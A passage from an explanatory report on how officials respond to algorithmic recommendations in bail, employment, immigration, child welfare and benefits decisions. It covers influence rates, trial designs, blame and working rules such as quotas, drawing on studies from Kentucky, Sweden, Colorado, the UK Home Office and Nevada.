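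| Cases in which they would have departed from it unaided | 100 | 500 |
| Cases in which the recommendation changed their decision | 60 | 300 |
| **Influence rate** | **60%** | **60%** |

The calculation is as follows:

*influence rate = (matches with the tool − matches without it) ÷ (all cases − matches without it)*

When officials would have disagreed with the tool, they give way six times out of ten in both offices. The tool changes the outcome for five times as many people in the second office, even though that office's lower adherence rate makes it look less tightly bound. A third office could have an adherence rate of 96 per cent and an influence rate of zero, if its officials would have matched the tool's recommendations in 960 cases without seeing them.

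The calculation assumes that no official who would have matched the tool's recommendation unaided departs from it after seeing it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call such departures "contrarian" decisions. They call a decision "yielding" if the official would have departed from the recommendation unaided but follows it after seeing it.

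Suppose officials in the first office make 20 contrarian decisions, perhaps because they distrust the tool and reconsider when it agrees with them. They keep only 880 of their original 900 matches. To reach 960, they must have yielded in 80 of the 100 disagreements, so the true influence rate is 80 per cent. The formula therefore gives a minimum when officials make contrarian decisions. Assuming they make none seems reasonable where staff treat the recommendation as a default, but less so where they resent it, as many in Poland apparently did.

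The same arithmetic applies to laboratory results. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), whose experiment Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that participants predicting reoffending changed their answers in 7 per cent of cases when they saw an algorithm's advice. Assuming every change was towards the advice, the influence rate would be 70 per cent if participants had initially disagreed with the algorithm in 10 per cent of cases, and 20 per cent if they had disagreed in 35 per cent.

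### How to find out what officials would have done

The most direct method is to show officials the recommendation in randomly chosen cases and hide it in the rest. The software still records a recommendation when it is hidden, so researchers can measure how often officials' decisions match recommendations they haven't seen. Because the split is random, this rate is a good estimate of how often officials would have matched the recommendation in the other cases without seeing it.

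The bail trial in the table used this method on 1,891 cases. Its adherence rate of 70 per cent covers only the cases in which the recommendation was visible, and is hard to interpret without the rate at which decisions matched the hidden recommendations. If that rate were 65 per cent, the influence rate would be about 14 per cent; if it were 40 per cent, the influence rate would be 50 per cent. It is also unclear how widely the result applies, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write of "judges" but Wang and Baiocchi describe an experiment with a single judge. If there was only one, the 70 per cent reflects that person's habits.

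The Swiss refugee trial instead varied the recommendation, giving officers a randomly drawn canton in the comparison group. Officers working unaided would seldom have picked the same canton. Even if they had done so in a fifth of cases, an adherence rate of 97 per cent would imply an influence rate of about 96 per cent. The Swiss figure is therefore much stronger evidence of influence than the similar figure from Poland. It does not show that officers felt pressure to comply, since an officer with no particular view on where a family should live has little reason to choose another canton.

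If an agency is unwilling to hide recommendations or show random ones, researchers can compare cases just below and just above a cutoff. This method is called regression discontinuity, and Albright used a modified form of it in Kentucky. In Sweden, a newly registered jobseeker with a score of 0.19 had almost the same prospects as one with 0.21, but the tool recommended a programme only for the first. Suppose 40 per cent of jobseekers just below the cutoff started a programme, compared with 10 per cent of those just above it. If nothing else changed at that score, the recommendation would have caused about 30 more in every 100 borderline jobseekers to start a programme.

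This method shows only what happens near the cutoff, where officials may be most open to persuasion because the case could go either way. It also fails if officials can push people across the cutoff. In Poland, a caseworker who wanted to help someone could choose answers that put that person just inside profile II. People on either side of the cutoff would then differ in whether a caseworker had tried to help them. Swedish caseworkers would have found it harder to aim for the cutoff because they couldn't see the score. The Swedish agency's practice of sometimes choosing the category at random for people near a boundary avoids the problem.

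Researchers can also use software faults to test whether a tool's scores influence staff. A child-protection tool might calculate the right risk scores but display some of them wrongly, so that families with the same correct score appear with different ones. If staff investigate the families with higher displayed scores more often, the display has influenced them. If they investigate both groups at the same rate, they are probably relying on other information. This comparison works only if the errors are unrelated to the families' circumstances. If missing records cause the errors, for example, the families with wrong scores may differ from the rest in ways that staff can see.

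Studies of courts more often compare decisions before and after a tool is introduced. This is the weakest of these methods, because laws, caseloads and judges change over the same period. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies of risk tools and rated more than half as being at serious risk of bias.

### Why a short trial can mislead

Officials may treat a tool's recommendations differently after a year of daily use than they did on the first day. Few trials test for this. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine or on general tasks, and only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lasted after the assistance stopped. The median participant made 28 decisions.

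Wang and Baiocchi split the effect of a tool into two parts. The immediate effect is the change when an official first sees a recommendation. The habituation effect is the further change in an official who has seen one in every earlier case. A short trial mostly measures the immediate effect and will miss a habituation effect that takes months to develop.

One of their simplified models describes officials who agree with a tool more often as they get used to it:

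*chance of matching the tool = unaided rate + immediate effect + (habituation effect × exposure)*

Exposure starts at 0 and approaches 1 as the official sees more recommendations. To see what this could mean in practice, take an official who would match the tool in 50 per cent of cases unaided. Let the immediate effect be 10 percentage points and the full habituation effect 20 points, and let each recommendation close 1 per cent of the remaining gap between exposure and 1. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how fast reliance grows in a real job centre. They give the following results:

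| Recommendations seen | Adherence rate | Influence rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 28 | 65% | 30% |
| 147 | 75% | 51% |
| Very many | 80% | 60% |

A trial of median length would end with the influence rate at half its eventual level. The third row matches the average number of decisions per caseworker in Rambjer's sample for 2022, so in this example a Swedish caseworker would still be growing more reliant on the tool at the end of a year.

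A longer trial does not always solve the problem. If the software hides half of the recommendations at random, officials get only half of the usual exposure, however long the trial lasts. In this example, adherence in the visible cases would level off at around 70 per cent and the influence rate at 40 per cent, instead of 80 and 60. Officials may also learn what the tool tends to recommend and apply it when the recommendation is hidden, so the hidden cases would no longer show what they would have done unaided. The researchers who ran the bail trial checked whether seeing earlier recommendations affected later decisions and found no evidence that it did, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

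Reliance can also fall. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that a tool recommending alternatives to prison in Virginia had less influence on sentencing over time. Wang and Baiocchi also model this decline, with officials who trust a tool less each time they notice an error. In a third model, officials gradually learn which recommendations to trust. Their adherence rate may barely change, because they follow more of the good recommendations and fewer of the bad ones. An agency that monitored only the overall rate could miss this improvement.

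Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial to separate the immediate effect of seeing recommendations from the effect of getting used to them. Some officials would always see the recommendations, some would never see them, and others would start or stop seeing them at staggered dates. On any given date, researchers could then compare officials who are new to the tool with those who have used it from the start and those who have never seen it.

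Such a trial needs many officials. In the paper's simulations of growing reliance, it needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate a tool's overall effect on outcomes more accurately than a case-by-case trial when habituation was strong, 833 when it was moderate, and about 3,700 when it was weak. Rambjer's sample had 892 caseworkers, slightly more than the moderate case requires. A large employment service might manage a trial of that size, but a single court could not.

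A further difficulty arises when places on a training course are scarce. If officials who see the recommendations send more people to the course, fewer places remain for everyone else, so the decisions of officials who have never seen the tool change too. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites instead, which works only if the sites do not share the same pool of course places. Poland had job centres in almost 350 towns and cities, so its ministry could have attempted this by introducing the tool at different job centres at different times.

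## Why do officials follow or reject a recommendation?

An agency's influence rate shows how often officials give way to a tool's recommendation, but not why. Suppose a judge plans to require money bail, learns that the tool recommends release, and releases the defendant. The recommendation may have convinced her that he poses less risk than she had assumed. Or she may think he is as risky as before, but feel safer releasing him because she can point to the recommendation if police arrest him again.

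The remedy depends on which explanation applies. If officials follow a tool because they believe it, better information about its errors should help them see when to depart from it. If they follow it because the personal consequences of wrongly departing from it would be too serious, they may follow a recommendation even when they know it is wrong.

### The same estimate, a different decision

Albright models a judge who weighs the personal cost of two options. If she requires money bail, the defendant may stay in jail because he cannot pay, and she bears some cost for detaining him. If she releases him without money bail, he may miss court or commit a crime, and the public may blame her. The model assumes that nobody blames a judge for misconduct after she has required money, since her caution then looks justified. She therefore requires money when:

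*chance of detention × cost of detention < chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct*

Suppose that requiring money bail leads to detention half the time, and that the judge counts detention as a loss of 2. Her expected loss from requiring bail is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If she counts misconduct after release as a loss of 10, releasing the defendant without money bail has the same expected loss when the chance of misconduct is 10 per cent. She requires money bail when the chance is higher.

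Suppose a law now recommends release, which shifts half of the blame for any misconduct from the judge to the legislature. Her penalty for misconduct falls from 10 to 5, so her threshold for requiring bail rises to a 20 per cent chance of misconduct. A defendant with a 15 per cent chance, who had to pay bail before the law, is now released without paying, even though the judge's estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

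A recommendation to detain could have the opposite effect. If it doubled the blame for a release that went wrong, from 10 to 20, her threshold would fall to 5 per cent. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a man given low bail committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

A Kentucky law of June 2011 made it possible to test the two explanations, because it added recommendations to risk levels that judges could already get. If recommendations only inform officials' predictions, the law should not have changed judges' decisions. If they also reduce blame, release without money bail should have become more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended it, but not for high-risk defendants, for whom it made no recommendation.

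### What Kentucky's judges did

Within 24 hours of an arrested person's arrival at the jail, a court employee phoned a judge to describe the case, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. Judges heard whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but not the score itself. Albright studied the first bail decision in about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013, when the scoring method stayed the same. The 2011 law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. She excluded those offences so that a change in the mix of defendants would not be mistaken for a change in how judges made decisions.

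Her first design, a difference-in-differences comparison, sets the change in release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants against the change for high-risk defendants over the same period. The release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants was initially 31 per cent, and it rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to the high-risk group. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

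Despite the increase of half, judges still required money, against the recommendation, in nearly four out of five cases where they would have done so without it. Without the recommendation, they would have required money in about 69 of every 100 low-risk and moderate-risk cases. The recommendation changed 15 of those 69 decisions, an influence rate of about 22 per cent.

The second design is a form of regression discontinuity, so it looks only at borderline cases, those close to the cutoff of 14 points. Simply comparing the two sides would mislead, because other things also change at 14 points. The label goes from moderate to high, and more of the defendants have earlier felony convictions. But these differences existed before the law too, so Albright subtracts the earlier gap in release rates from the later one. She makes the same comparison between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes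 but the recommendation does not:

| Boundary | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges released 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points, so an increase of 6.2 percentage points is a relative increase of about 40 per cent.

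The law required court employees to tell judges the risk level, which had previously been optional. Some judges may therefore have started using the predictions and the recommendations at the same time, which would make their effects hard to separate. The comparison between 5 and 6 points helps with this problem. If every judge had already been using the levels, the gap between low and moderate risk should have stayed the same. It rose from 7.9 to 9.9 points, from which Albright infers that judges had used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

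In the other 20 per cent, judges may have reacted to a label they had not used before. Albright calculates that this could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation itself therefore raised the release rate for borderline cases by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30 to 40 per cent.

The 80 per cent figure is somewhat uncertain. It assumes that judges used the levels equally often at both boundaries, and that those who had not used them would have reacted as the others did. It also depends on less than three months of data from before the law, and the 2.0-point change is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The range of 30 to 40 per cent allows for uncertainty about how judges used the levels, but not for all the statistical noise in the underlying estimates.

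Cases that were plainly low risk provide a simpler and more persuasive check. About 7 per cent of cases involved a misdemeanour (a minor offence) and a defendant with no risk factors. Judges did not need a tool to know that these defendants were low risk, yet release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in these cases too, from 66 per cent. The rise also counts against another explanation based on beliefs, which is that the law taught judges that "moderate" meant safer than they had thought. The labels came without percentages, so this was possible, but the law can hardly have taught judges much about a first-time defendant on a minor charge.

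### Was it blame?

Kentucky is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing predictions. It is weaker evidence that judges were worried about blame. They may instead have thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, or found it easier to agree with a default than to justify departing from it. Albright claims only that the results are consistent with reduced liability. Her direct evidence for that explanation is anecdotal, such as statements by New York judges that they had released people only because the law forced them to.

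Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) looked for this shift of blame in two survey experiments with three representative American samples. They found no support for the expected pattern, whether a judge agreed or disagreed with the algorithm. Advice from an algorithm also made no significant difference compared with advice from other sources.

This is a problem for the blame explanation but doesn't refute it, because judges respond to the blame they expect. A judge may worry about one notorious case and a hostile election campaign rather than the views of the average survey respondent. The bail judges who followed detention recommendations more often just before partisan elections seem to have had a similar worry. Nobody has yet measured what judges expect to happen to them after a mistake and compared it with how they respond to a tool.

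### A penalty for departing

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, officials face an extra penalty for a mistake if they went against the recommendation, whereas in Albright's they face a smaller penalty if they followed it. The extra penalty might be an audit or a reprimand. It might also be psychological, since people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and a recommendation can set the point from which they measure losses.

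Their official chooses between a safe option, such as detention, and a risky one, such as release. Without a recommendation, she releases a defendant if the chance of misconduct is no higher than:

*cost of needless detention ÷ (cost of needless detention + cost of a bad release)*

Suppose an official's loss is 1 from needless detention and 9 from a release that goes wrong. She detains when the probability that a release will go wrong is above 1 ÷ 10, or 10 per cent. If the tool recommends detention, and a release that goes wrong now adds a further 10 to her loss, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent. If the tool recommends release, and needless detention adds a further 1, the threshold rises to 2 ÷ 11, or about 18 per cent.

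A recommendation also contains information, and the model separates its effect on the judge's estimate of risk from its effect on her threshold for detention. Suppose she talks to a defendant and estimates his risk at 6 per cent. The tool recommends detention, and she sensibly raises her estimate to 8 per cent. That is still below her original threshold of 10 per cent, so on the original costs she should release him. But the recommendation has also lowered her threshold to 5 per cent, so she detains him. The tool may have improved her estimate, but it also led her to a decision she would have rejected on the merits.

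What the judge learned from talking to the defendant then doesn't affect the outcome. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this loss can make any recommendation worse than none. The pressure affects officials most when they are unsure. An official who is certain of the right answer doesn't expect to make a mistake, so a penalty for mistakes doesn't deter her.

They suggest that the tool recommend the over-followed option less often, or give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Without a recommendation, the judge in the example would keep her 6 per cent estimate and her 10 per cent threshold, and release the defendant. She would also lose the information in the recommendation, so withholding it helps only when the pressure to follow it does more harm than the information does good. These results are theoretical, and the paper does not test them on working officials.

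In the main version of this model, the official and the agency want the same thing, so extra pressure can only make decisions worse. That does not describe Kentucky very well, because the law recommended release without money bail far more often than judges had been granting it. As Albright points out, citing McLaughlin and Spiess, if fear of blame had made judges more cautious than the legislature wanted, a recommendation that reduced the blame would have brought their decisions closer to the legislature's policy. Whether that was an improvement depends on how much jailing one would accept to prevent a given number of missed court dates and new arrests.

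Albright's version, in which a recommendation gives judges political cover if a release goes wrong, also fits Kentucky more easily. A penalty on departing from recommendations would explain the rise in releases only if judges felt worse about needlessly requiring money once the law had recommended against it. That mistake is almost invisible, because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

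### Immigration officers without a release recommendation

In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases proceed. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) examines the effects of a change the agency made to its risk tool on 5 June 2017. Before the change, the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. Afterwards, it never recommended release, referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

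Hausman compared decisions just before and just after that date and found that releases fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though the tool was now recommending detention for people it would previously have recommended releasing. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

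Hausman reports that before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Officers might have done this because releasing someone against the tool's advice was risky for them and detaining someone against it was not, but they would have done the same if they simply favoured detention. Officers, unlike judges, answer to supervisors, and Hausman suggests that this lack of independence may explain why they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain.

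The study cannot separate beliefs from costs as well as Albright's can, because ICE changed the flight-risk scores along with the recommendations, and Hausman says he cannot measure how much each change contributed. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), which uses ICE records from 2013 to 2019, presents evidence that officers began to dissent from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, shortly after President Trump took office, and that this led to the change in June. If so, the software formalised a policy that officers had already begun to carry out, which means that officials can shape a tool as well as follow its recommendations. The tool may still have had an effect of its own, since Hausman finds a sudden drop in June itself.

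### Trust, distrust and stereotypes

Psychologists have focused more on belief, particularly on how much weight people give to advice because it comes from a computer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In one experiment, participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias would have led the first group to follow the prediction more, but neither this experiment nor a second one found evidence of this.

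Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) defines it as preferring human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better. The paper also describes a milder form, in which people prefer humans without clear evidence about which performs better. But experiments do not always find aversion. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments with lay people, including one in which they made numerical estimates about something they had seen. Participants followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

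People making a numerical estimate don't have a career at stake or anyone to answer to, so these results may not carry over to a job centre or a court. Survey experiments with police and legal professionals come somewhat closer to those settings. The professionals expressed scepticism about algorithms but were still willing to use the recommendations in their decisions, much like the Polish caseworkers who called profiling useless but hardly ever corrected it. An agency therefore cannot use a staff survey about trust to find out whether its tool is deciding outcomes.

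Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and resisting it when it doesn't. The second teacher experiment tested this by varying the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were inclined to follow the prediction when it forecast low performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from a human expert.

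An overall adherence rate could hide selective adherence. Suppose officials follow 80 per cent of a tool's recommendations for each of two ethnic groups, but reject mainly harsh recommendations for one group and mainly lenient ones for the other. The rates match, but the second group gets worse treatment. Something similar may happen in bail courts. Hausman notes earlier research in which judges often set a high bond even when an algorithm predicted little risk, particularly for Black defendants.

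### Caseworkers who kept their own view

Most of this research infers officials' reasons from their decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) instead uses transcripts of what officials said to each other while deciding. The transcripts cover 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of child-protection caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect and either closed each case or sent it for investigation.

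The county randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score from 1 to 20. The score predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, using 460 pieces of information from past child-protection and benefits records but nothing from the new report. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of removal, compared with 35 per cent for those with a score of 20. The teams were supposed to discuss the case and reach an assessment before looking at the score.

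Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores. They welcomed a score that matched their own assessment and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question one. Scores in the middle frustrated them. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and another described such scores as "useless". The screen also showed the removal rate for every score, but no team chose a percentage above which it would normally investigate.

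When an extreme score conflicted with the team's decision, caseworkers usually looked for faults in the tool rather than in the decision. They said it gave too much weight to old records or alcohol, or had no information about the family's present situation. One team closed a case with a score of 19 because the concerns about the parents were old and the agency had already investigated them.

Some of these objections were sound, since the tool did lack the new report. Others were guesses about how the tool worked. Caseworkers sometimes assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. Their three hours of training had not covered the technical details.

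Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, saw a score of 16 and reconsidered whether scratching could explain the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about closing a report of sexual abuse, and the team alerted colleagues who were already responsible for the child. Both changes were towards more intervention. Caseworkers in another discussion showed some fear of blame, worrying that the score might lead a supervisor to reverse their decision to close a case, but this fear rarely determined decisions.

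Across the reports, the scores had no statistically significant association with the teams' decisions. The score estimated a child's long-term risk, whereas the team had to decide whether a particular allegation needed investigating. A child in a troubled family can have a high score when a neighbour reports something trivial. The lack of association therefore does not show that caseworkers were careless with the tool.

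### Why Colorado differed from Kentucky

Caseworkers in Colorado mostly kept to their own decisions, while many judges in Kentucky changed theirs. The most obvious difference is that Kentucky law specified the action to take, while Colorado's caseworkers received only a score and decided for themselves what to do about it. No rule specified whether they should close or investigate a case with a score of 12, for example.

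That cannot be the whole explanation, because Kentucky's judges responded to risk levels even before there were any recommendations, when the gap between low-risk and moderate-risk defendants was 7.9 points. But the labels "low" and "moderate" are easier to act on than scores of 8 and 12 out of 20, even without a recommended action.

The timing and setting also differed. A judge heard the risk level during a short phone call, before deciding. In Colorado, a group spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report and had usually reached a view by the time it saw the score. For the group to follow a score that contradicted its view, someone had to persuade colleagues to reopen a decision they had just made.

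The blame explanation would also predict a difference between Kentucky and Colorado. Kentucky's law gave judges political cover for release, the option most likely to embarrass them. A low score gave Colorado caseworkers much less cover, because no legislature had said they should close such cases. A high score could only make closing a case look worse, which fits the direction of the two changes. The explanation also fits the results of a larger trial in the same county. Eiermann and colleagues report that access to the scores made caseworkers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones.

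The Kentucky study could detect much smaller effects than the Colorado study. In borderline Kentucky cases, the recommendation changed about 5 or 6 decisions in every 100, which Albright could measure only because she had so many cases. The Colorado study found two changed decisions in 207 reports, only some of which came with a score. If about 100 did, a true rate of 5 in 100 could plausibly produce so few changes by chance. A rate of 15 in 100, as for Kentucky's low-risk and moderate-risk defendants as a whole, almost certainly could not. Transcripts also don't show when someone changed their mind without saying so.

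No study has tested these explanations against each other. A county could do so by randomly giving some teams a score alone and others the same score with a recommended action. Half of each group would see it before their discussion and half afterwards. If the recommended action changed decisions even among teams that had already settled on their own estimate of the risk, belief would be an unlikely explanation.

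## Which working rules turn optional guidance into a requirement?

An official may disagree with a recommendation and not fear blame for rejecting it, but still follow it because rejecting it would take an hour she doesn't have. Her agency decides how much paperwork a rejection requires, how many cases she must finish in a week, and which options appear on her screen. These working rules can make a formally optional recommendation hard to reject, and the agency can change them without changing the tool or the law.

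### When disagreeing takes more work

Suppose accepting a recommendation takes one minute and rejecting it takes eleven. An official will reject it only if she thinks the improvement is worth ten more minutes. She will probably still stop a serious mistake, but she may let a small one through, especially if dozens of cases are waiting.

The Swedish employment service attached different amounts of work to different departures from its 2022 tool. Rambjer describes these rules:

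| Tool recommended | Caseworker preferred | What the caseworker needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Search or Intensive Support | Job Search Assistance | A committee's approval |
| Job Search Assistance | Independent Search or Intensive Support | A recorded reason |
| Independent Search | Intensive Support | Nothing further |
| Intensive Support | Independent Search | Nothing further |

The stricter rules all concern Job Search Assistance, the coaching that private companies provide. The agency used the tool mainly to decide who was eligible for this coaching and to control how many people received it. The agency strongly advised caseworkers against overriding a recommendation for this coaching, but did not tell them to follow the other recommendations strictly.

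Having to record a reason does not seem to have deterred many caseworkers. They recorded 3,161 departures from recommendations for Job Search Assistance, and the tool made about 5,000 such recommendations in Rambjer's 2022 sample. If both figures cover the same cases, caseworkers rejected more than 60 per cent of these recommendations. In 86 per cent of the recorded departures, they wrote the reason in their own words, although the software offered eight ready-made reasons.

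The committee was probably a bigger obstacle, because it could refuse requests. Counting only its refusals could miss caseworkers who never applied because they expected to lose or did not want to wait. To measure the committee's full effect, the agency would have had to drop the approval rule for some caseworkers and compare their decisions with those of the rest.

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies fixed rules to migrants' records and recommends people for enforcement steps, such as preparing their removal from the country. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. Privacy International, a campaign group, complained about the tool in its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), drawing largely on documents released under freedom of information law. The group alleges that IPIC nudges staff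 towards accepting recommendations, because they must explain only rejections.

The training materials quoted in the complaint support this, although the explanation can be very short. A caseworker who rejects a recommendation about removals has to choose a reason from a drop-down menu, which includes "reason not listed". Writing anything more is optional. According to the materials, the reasons help the Home Office find faults in its rules and data. But in its own evaluation of IPIC, the Home Office found that staff picked "not listed" disproportionately often. Many of the recorded reasons therefore cannot have been much help, and the finding also suggests that meeting the requirement often took staff no more than a click or two.

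The *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in Britain, summarises the Home Office's position in a freedom of information case. The Home Office says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. It also says that accepting one does not by itself trigger any action, because a member of staff must still enter the action in the main casework system. If so, accepting also takes work. Rejecting may involve more than choosing a reason, since Privacy International reports that the caseworker must make sure the same recommendation does not come back. Without timings for both, nobody can say how unequal the effort is.

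The ICO accepted the Home Office's account, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents, not whether IPIC complied with data protection law. Staff also accepted more recommendations than under the previous system, according to the Home Office evaluation. Privacy International treats this as a sign of rubber-stamping, but acceptance would also rise if IPIC found more suitable cases than staff had found by searching for themselves.

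Kentucky's judges could override a recommendation by saying a few words on the phone, and they usually did so when they disagreed with it. This fits the idea that a recommendation stays optional when it is easy to override. The evidence is weak, though, because these judges differ from caseworkers in many other ways, including their independence from supervisors.

### Targets and one-sided checks

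A target for how often officials follow recommendations can make those recommendations binding in practice, even if rejecting one takes no extra time. An official can reject any single recommendation, but every rejection counts against her at the end of the month.

nH Predict is a tool used in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that provide public health cover in the United States, mainly for older people. It predicts how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, the plaintiffs allege that the insurer set targets for staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from the predictions.

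One per cent of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours. If a target that tight applied to each patient, it would leave almost no discretion. If it applied to an employee's average, she could extend one patient's stay only by shortening others. Patients would then compete for days of care much as refugees compete for places, even though the insurer had no fixed number of days to give out.

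UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It describes nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says it bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The ruling did not decide whether the insurer had set such a target.

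The Home Office told the ICO that it has no targets for how many IPIC recommendations staff accept or reject. But managers can produce reports on all activity in the tool over periods of up to six months. These reports can help an agency spot a faulty rule, for example if every caseworker rejects the same kind of recommendation. They could also make staff cautious about rejecting recommendations if managers used them to single out people who do so often.

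Quality checks can also favour one outcome, even without a target. The Home Office has used another tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, for migrants who must wear a GPS ankle tag while on immigration bail. It recommends either keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracking device. According to training materials that Privacy International obtained, if a caseworker keeps the tag, the quality checker reports the outcome and any feedback. But if the caseworker chooses the handheld device, the checker can find the person unsuitable for it and send the case back to be changed.

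A caseworker who wants to avoid redoing cases therefore has a reason to keep the tag on. The check applies even when the caseworker follows the tool's recommendation to move someone to the handheld device, so a recommendation to keep the tag is safer to follow. Supervisors at the American immigration agency ICE created a similar imbalance by overruling releases more often than detentions.

None of these cases shows how much a target or a one-sided check changes decisions. To measure that, an agency would need to introduce the target or check in some offices before others, and record what staff intend to decide before they see the recommendation.

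### A finished draft and a long queue

Some tools draft the decision as well as recommending it. In Nevada, people who are refused unemployment benefit can appeal to a referee, who holds a hearing and writes a decision. The state's employment department hired Google to provide a system that reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim, and drafts the decision for a referee to review.

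The department had an urgent reason to want the system, with more than 10,000 appeals waiting in mid-2024, about 1,500 of them left over from the pandemic. It was also short of staff, according to American City and County's *Nevada has a large backlog of unemployment benefits appeals* (2024). Writing a determination took about three hours on average. Officials said the system could cut that to five minutes, though only in some cases, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

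A daily quota can turn optional guidance into a requirement. Suppose a referee works seven and a half hours a day and needs half an hour to check and approve a draft, but three hours to write a determination from scratch. If her department expects ten decisions a day, she can approve nine drafts and rewrite one. If it expects twelve, she has the same legal power to reject a draft, but she can't rewrite even one without missing her quota or working late.

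Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases* reports that Michele Evermore, a former official at the US Department of Labor, had a similar worry about pressure to clear the backlog. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer with Nevada Legal Services, pointed out that a district court cannot replace the referee's judgement with its own on questions of fact. If the draft misstates what a witness said and the referee overlooks it, an appeal to the court may therefore not correct the mistake.

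Nevada's referees have an advantage over many officials who review a tool's output, because they conducted the hearing. Carl Stanfield, the department's IT administrator, said in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that this helps them know what to look for when they check a draft. A referee who heard the claimant explain why she left her job can notice if the draft gives another reason. This protection weakens if weeks pass between the hearing and the review, or if the hearing had many witnesses. Stanfield said hearings can last up to five hours and a complicated determination could take a day to write. The draft saves the most time in those cases, but it is also hardest to check from memory.

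In May 2025 Stanfield said the backlog was "pretty much caught up now", and Route Fifty credits the new system. But Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), an Associated Press story from 10 March 2026, reports that the department was still rolling the tool out, after disappointing accuracy had delayed it. The department may have used an early version in 2025, or it may have cleared most of the backlog in other ways, so the smaller backlog is poor evidence that the tool saved much time. The delay suggests that the department was willing to hold the tool back when its drafts were not good enough.

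If the backlog really has gone, referees should also be under less pressure to approve drafts. How long that lasts depends on staffing. A department that assumes each decision now takes a few minutes may not replace referees who leave, and those who remain will then need the drafts to keep up.

Tools don't always save time, either. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of observation at an American child welfare agency. Caseworkers there, already short of time, had to collect and enter information about families for several algorithmic tools and do extra work to repair the problems the tools caused. An agency that cuts staff because it expects faster decisions could therefore leave caseworkers with less time to question a recommendation than before.

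Many Polish caseworkers had too little time to consider profiles in detail, and lack of time is a plausible reason for following a tool. But the evidence from Poland and Nevada consists of accounts by staff, officials and observers, and does not compare similar officials with different caseloads.

### When the places run out

An official with plenty of time and no targets may still be unable to change an outcome if there is nothing left to give. American homelessness services face this problem constantly. Under a process called coordinated entry, local agencies typically assess people with a shared questionnaire, combine the results into a common list and offer vacant housing to those ranked most vulnerable.

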